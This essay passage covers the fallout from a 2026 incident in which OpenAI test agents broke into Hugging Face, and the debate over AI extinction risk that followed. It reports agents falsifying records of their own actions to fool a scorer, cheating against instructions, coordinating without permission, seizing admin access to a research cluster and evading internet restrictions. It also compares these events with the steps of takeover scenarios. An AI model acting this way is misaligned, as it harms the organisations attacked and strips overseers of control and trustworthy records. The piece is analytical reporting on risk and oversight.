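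OpenAI and Coxon both called the break-in a "warning shot". The best support for this is that agents learned to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small and obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a separate summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But incident investigators would read the same records, so agents that wanted to deceive them could use the same methods.

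In later, more reassuring tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked that figure. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

These descriptions are more compatible than the people giving them suggest, since a company can have poor security and also train models that cheat. But the choice of description affects who looks responsible. OpenAI called the break-in a warning "for us and for the world", which presents it as a problem for the whole industry, while Bonta was suing one company.

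### What the break-in caused and what merely followed

OpenAI responded to the break-in by deactivating the model mainly responsible and restricting access to it. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. But OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards because of the hacking ability of its next model, Astra, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to the break-in.

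A wider pause in September had a different trigger. The Press Trust of India reported that it followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected the September incident within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. If so, OpenAI's changes after July had improved its ability to detect incidents more than its ability to stop a run.

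"Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter on the speed of AI development, is harder to attribute to the break-in because calls to slow down go back at least to the open letter of March 2023.

In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. But Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

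A coalition of 15 states responded to the break-in by demanding information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had kept the model for internal research, but the word "released" could give the impression that the public was using it.

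California sent OpenAI a subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give them details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). IBTimes UK added that OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public, and that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

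METR keeps a separate count, which stood at 44 when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It covers several developers and includes cases of agents faking results as well as cases of agents escaping from tests. The three figures therefore cannot show whether such incidents are becoming more common.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be small for a company of OpenAI's size:

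80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had yet ruled on the claims.

### Which steps of an extinction scenario it settles

The table compares the break-in with common steps in AI takeover stories, including those RAND's researchers thought extinction would require.

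| Step | Evidence from the break-in |
|---|---|
| AI agents pursue an aim their developers did not intend | They tried to cheat on a test, against their instructions |
| They act against real organisations | They broke into Hugging Face |
| Separate agents work together without permission | About 700 did |
| They hide what they are doing from people | OpenAI took until 20 July to connect them to the attack, but they had mostly tried to fool a scorer |
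| They continue when people try to stop them | They set up a new message board after repairs erased an earlier one, but Hugging Face locked them out |
| They control weapons or factories | None |
| They can keep running without people | None |
| They aim to kill people | None |

The first three steps have now happened at least once, under particular conditions. Critics who called any of them impossible were wrong, but these events don't weaken the argument of those who doubted only the last three.

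If an event confirms a step in a scenario, someone who had given that step probability p should divide their estimate for the whole scenario by p, provided their other estimates stay the same. A person who saw a 20% chance of agents attacking a real company unprompted, and a 1% chance of extinction if they did, should move from 0.2% to 1%. Someone who had put the first step at 90%, with the same 1% for the second, should move only from 0.9% to 1%. The break-in should therefore affect sceptics of that step most, and bring their estimates closer to those of people who already expected it.

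The other estimates may change, however. The later steps look a little more likely when agents persuade each other to ignore their doubts, and less likely when agents refuse or monitoring works.

The part of the incident closest to the published scenarios took place inside OpenAI, where agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. In *AI 2027* and the story of Sable, the takeover also begins inside the developer, where a system could interfere with monitoring or with the training of its successors. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this part of the incident because the period OpenAI had set for their review ended on 13 July.

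Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told CBS that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". In November he still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Coxon is far more worried, but also said that current models pose no risk of extinction. They disagree about future systems, and a break-in by the models of July 2026 is only indirect evidence about those.

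## The September 2026 extinction warning and the question of how

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence.

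The thread spread quickly. Mint reported more than 125 million views, and by 10 September the count had passed 150 million, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, a column for Fortune. Three days later, *How AI 'Could kill us all'* in Tom's Guide reported 164.8 million. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen and can count the same person more than once, so the number of people who read the thread will be much lower. Still, Forlini thought this might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream. A friend who covers the arts for a local news outlet had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

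Coxon had spent three years at the two companies combined, only four months of it at Anthropic, though NDTV described him as leaving Anthropic after three years. He told Axios that he had left before any of his shares vested, which counts against the suspicion that he was trying to raise the company's value. Mint reported that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. That is milder than his claim in the thread that neither company was acting responsibly.

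### A belief, a number and two dates

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the risk from present models was low, but he feared a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. According to IBTimes Australia, he said, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," because the worst current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure.

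Much of the coverage put Coxon's date next to Hubinger's number, but they cover different periods. The end of the decade was about 4.3 years away, whereas Hubinger was talking about ten years. If the chance is exactly 10% over ten years, and the danger is the same in every year, the chance by the end of 2030 is

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Hubinger said "more than" 10% and did not say how he would spread that risk over the years, so nobody can properly convert his figure to a different period. But a reader who took him to mean 10% by 2030 may have more than doubled his estimate for that date.

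Coxon's most famous sentence is also about what people in the industry believe. Hubinger's reply is good evidence of those beliefs, and so is a post by Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who wrote that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. The thread offered little to help readers judge whether those researchers are right.

### The missing path

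The thread described part of a path to extinction, in which future systems would be able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources. It did not explain how they would then kill people. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he pointed to the July break-in at Hugging Face. He later wrote on X that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and that it was unfortunately "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

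He may have meant that nobody can know the moves of a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue with their chess example. Or he may have had a scenario in mind and expected people to laugh at it. Someone who thinks the moves are unknowable has to defend the general claims about what a superintelligence would want and be able to do, while someone who fears ridicule could tell the story and see which step people reject. A lack of published scenarios was not the problem, since some already existed, including *AI 2027*.

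Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, used a standard formula from risk analysis to show what was missing:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The exposure is clear enough, since it includes everyone alive and perhaps everyone who would have lived later. But the hazard was just "AI", which he thought far too imprecise for a discussion of human extinction. Without a specific hazard, no one can estimate the vulnerability either. For example, people on a remote island are much less vulnerable to a virus than to a change in the atmosphere.

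Benthall also made fun of the phrase in his title that another researcher had used, and asked what could be as bad as extinction. A reasonable answer is permanent loss of control over humanity's future, even if everyone survived.

### How journalists filled the gap

News outlets began to publish lists of the ways in which AI might kill everyone. Gulf News' explainer is one of the more careful.

| Path | What Gulf News explained | What it left open |
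|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | AI leads countries to fire missiles at each other, and a nuclear winter follows. RAND thought that safeguards prevent this at present | Why nobody would survive, which RAND doubted |
| Engineered disease | People use AI to design a pathogen and release it in several places | How it would reach isolated communities |
| Misalignment | AI harms people because they get in the way of its goal, as in a thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips | How the AI would get the means to do it |
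| Taking over the internet | Hacked computers attack power grids, water systems and banks | Nothing about extinction, because Gulf News says this might not end humanity |

The first two rows explain how large numbers of people could die, but humans play a large part in both. Gulf News says that for many researchers the danger is that people will use AI against their enemies. That is a serious danger, but Coxon and Hubinger were warning about a superintelligence that nobody controls. The third row covers their concern but gives the least detail about how anyone would die. A reader could finish the article knowing several ways AI might contribute to a disaster without knowing how the one Coxon feared would happen.

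Centrum.cz's Czech explainer *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo* ("Experts described how AI could exterminate humanity") quoted more people who disagreed with each other. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey thought a really clever AI would realise it depended on people for materials, energy, cooling and data. RAND and critics of the 2023 extinction statement had made much the same point. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaigning group ControlAI, replied in effect that billions of competing AI agents would treat people as collateral damage.

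Centrum.cz also credits Miotti with the idea of humanity's gradual "disarmament". That is probably a mistranslation of "gradual disempowerment", the term researchers use for people slowly handing over decisions to machines. The article repeats the early explanation that the July agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, even though investigators had disputed it by then.

According to support theory, listing paths to extinction should make it seem more likely than the word "extinction" alone does. Nobody seems to have tested whether these articles had that effect. Their more obvious weakness is that they presented every path as about equally credible, so readers could not tell which steps experts dispute.

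### Amodei and the internet

Four days after the thread, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a more specific warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had become convinced that AI companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the July break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the break-in, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hacked computers that obey whoever hacked them. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

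This would be a catastrophe, but far short of extinction. For comparison, the White House estimated the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion.

The scenario has several advantages over Coxon's thread. It starts from a real event and changes only the agents' capability. It has a time frame, from about mid-March to mid-September 2027. It also leads fairly directly to a policy, because if the danger is capability growing faster than alignment, slowing capability growth should help. But it will still be hard to check. Amodei said that a swarm could be *capable* of this, so if the internet is fine in October 2027, he may have been wrong, the companies may have been careful, or no swarm may have tried.

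News reports changed his figures. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) kept "6-12 months" in the headline, but its first paragraph said "within half a year". Gulf News wrote "within months" and changed hundreds of billions of dollars to billions. It also reported that some experts thought the internet was too divided for bots to plausibly take over all of it. This is a good objection to the word "entire", since the internet consists of many networks running different software, and a single flaw exposes only some of them. But agents that can find new flaws would not be limited to one, and a botnet that controlled a tenth of the world's computers would still be a serious threat.

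Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, and compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

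Sam Altman agreed on the same day and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Coxon had gone further than any of them, suggesting that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

### The objections

Forlini complained that Coxon's post was vague, had no proof, and gave the public and regulators nothing specific to act on. She wanted emails, screenshots and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". This criticism is fair when applied to his charge that the companies were behaving irresponsibly, because documents can prove that kind of claim. They would do less to support his claim about extinction. An email in which an executive ignored a warning would show that the executive was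 reckless, but it wouldn't explain how the AI would kill everyone. Forlini was also a little hard on him about remedies, since he at least proposed a temporary ban.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and blamed the journalists who interviewed them. When Coxon answered CNN's question with the July break-in, Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Ball also noticed that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his number. Both would have been good questions. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that when Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate above 10% "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god". Viewers would have learned more if the presenter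 had asked Hinton which steps he had in mind.

In the second article, Ball argued that the way to answer such warnings is to address their framing, and that probabilities matter little. He thinks the industry has taught the public to treat its engineers as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. That may explain why people believed Coxon so readily, but Ball can't show that Coxon was wrong without discussing probabilities.

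In an article for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) put forward the distraction hypothesis. She wrote that talk of existential risk was a very convenient way for companies to avoid harms that were already known, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Her argument was about companies and their critics in politics, and a poll can't show what companies find convenient. But the public does not seem to have lost interest in those harms. In a national poll the following month, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres.

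Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the arguments "don't really hold water". He called them science fiction and said they help AI companies recruit. Paul Scharre wrote in 2017 that chicken wire would stop the drones in *Slaughterbots*, a specific objection that his opponents could answer. Guerrero-Saade may have equally good reasons, but his point about recruitment does not show which part of the arguments is wrong.

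Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He said people had absorbed the idea from films, and he put it on a level with an alien invasion. He contrasted it with biological warfare, which he considers real. The two risks overlap, because one of the usual scenarios for extinction by AI is biological warfare in which an AI system helps or takes the lead. Mounk also mentioned a possibility some people have raised, that AI models might copy the plots of such films and novels because they learn from them too.

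Gary Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of how people think inside the two companies plausible and disturbing. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* highlighted another of his points, that most people in the industry who expect extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. This is probably the most useful of the objections, because experts in those fields could help answer it. A virologist, for example, can judge whether a disease could reach everyone, which a machine learning expert usually can't. RAND did work of this kind in 2025, though it didn't estimate how likely extinction was.

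Talking Points Memo also ridiculed the estimates themselves, as numbers that people produce without any framework. Arguments for taking action have the same problem. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same arithmetic of expected deaths as Huw Price. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average. The multiplication is correct, but there is no more evidence for the 0.1 than for Hubinger's 10%. To know whether mathematics would help at all, one needs some idea of what goes wrong and where a theorem could prevent it. Gowers does not claim to know whether it would help. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he was unsure how worried to be and decided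 he should work it out.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker had been dismissing such fears for years, and in September Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and gave his reasons in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the letter, reports that he thinks scenarios like the paper-clip machine confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he admitted that he had underestimated language models and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and legal liability.

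Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He said that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He cited research in which one common factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also recalled a joke paper that uses Pinker's reasoning to conclude that no machine can be larger than a human, because objects are big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

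Alexander has the stronger case on this part, which was a specific disagreement about the future. In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but they did.

The point about observation and experiment is harder to answer. A model's test scores can double without it learning whether a particular virus spreads between people. Somebody has to find that out in a laboratory or by releasing the virus. An AI system that needs months of laboratory work would be easier to catch than one that can design everything without experiments. The laboratory work is a step in a scenario, and biologists could help estimate how much is needed.

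The argument became more precise than the one about Coxon's thread. Pinker conceded a factual error, and he and Alexander share several worries about what people or badly controlled agents might do with AI. They disagree about whether a very capable system would seek power for itself, and about what to do. Alexander put the chance of extinction at 20% in June and wants an international agreement to slow AI down. But the argument became more precise through debate about general premises, and the only scenario Pinker singled out was the paper-clip machine, a thought experiment from 2003 that nobody offers as a forecast. The exchange was also bad-tempered. Alexander joked that he had proposed a debate because duels were illegal, and he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

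### What politicians did with the warning

Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to an ABC News report carried in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. He also opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. Neither response addresses any account of how AI would kill people, but the second raises a real difficulty that Amodei had acknowledged by making global agreement his last step. China also rejected Amodei's call, according to a Rest of World headline that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

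Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. He told *Newsnight* that when the experts themselves give such warnings, you would have to be a "moron" not to listen. When AI Impacts tested the argument from expert opinion on the public, it did worse than a text about music.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. Six days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it a "constitution".

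A company could accept every one of those measures without believing that AI might kill anyone, since auditors and board committees are ordinary ways of managing a business. This made the accord easy to sign, but it also means the signatures are not evidence that anyone in government had found a scenario convincing. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies, which he based on the July break-in, comes closest to a policy that follows from a described danger.

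### What the polls show

Pollsters asked Americans about extinction several times that autumn. Politico polled 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after the thread. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported the results under a headline saying that most people think AI "could do this to humanity". To reach that majority, it counted the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total falls from 63% to 37%.

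| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, mid-September | AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity, or almost certainly will | 37% | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| Politico, mid-September | Pause AI development | 48% | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AP-NORC, before the November elections | AI is developing too fast | 64% | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

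(Politico sorted people by how they voted in 2024, so its columns are not quite the same groups as the others.)

The two parties were closer on the size of the risk than on what to do about it, though some remedies had wide support. About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A CBS poll of 16 to 18 September found that opinions did not closely follow party lines, and that very few people wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

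The October poll also gives a rough check on the distraction hypothesis. After a month of headlines about extinction, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Extinction came last among the risks The Pulse of NH listed, at 33%. People had evidently not stopped worrying about jobs, though a single poll cannot show whether they would have worried more without the headlines.

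These polls do not establish a trend, because their questions differed. The Pew Research Center, however, has for years asked Americans the same question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Concern rose sharply between 2021 and the summer of 2023, a period that includes both the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement. It then stayed level for two years and was no higher after the publication of *AI 2027*. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in 2021, but the two parties were level by 2025. Democrats may now be clearly more worried, but comparing Pew's results with the polls in the table cannot show whether or when that change happened, because Pew asks about daily life and the other questions are about extinction and the speed of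 development.

Even with identical questions, small changes would mean little. The CBS poll had a margin of error of 2.5 points. The margin for a change between two polls of that size is

√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points

A change in the party gap is harder still to detect, because it involves four smaller groups. With 700 people from each party in each poll, the margin for each group is about 3.7 points, and the margin for a change in the gap is

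√(4 × 3.7²) ≈ 7.4 points

The difference between the gaps of 9 and 16 points in the table is within that range, before allowing for the different wording.

There is even less evidence about salience. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high may still vote on the price of food, and a poll question about how risky AI is would not show that. In August the AI Futures Project had found no rise in AI's place among the public's priorities on the measure it had chosen in advance. Pollsters could repeat that measure cheaply. They could also ask again whether people agree with the 2023 extinction statement, as 59% did when Rethink Priorities first asked.

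Even if they do, and concern turns out to have jumped in September, it would be hard to attribute the rise to Coxon's thread, which came less than two weeks after the investigators' reports on the break-in and four days before Amodei's essay. Forlini thought that the break-in had already raised public anxiety to a record level, and that this was one reason the thread spread. If so, concern contributed to the warning's success as well as resulting from it. The researchers who studied *The Day After* had answers from before the broadcast and could compare people who had watched it with people who had not. A similar study of September 2026 would need a panel of people who had answered the same questions in August, including enough who had never heard of Coxon.
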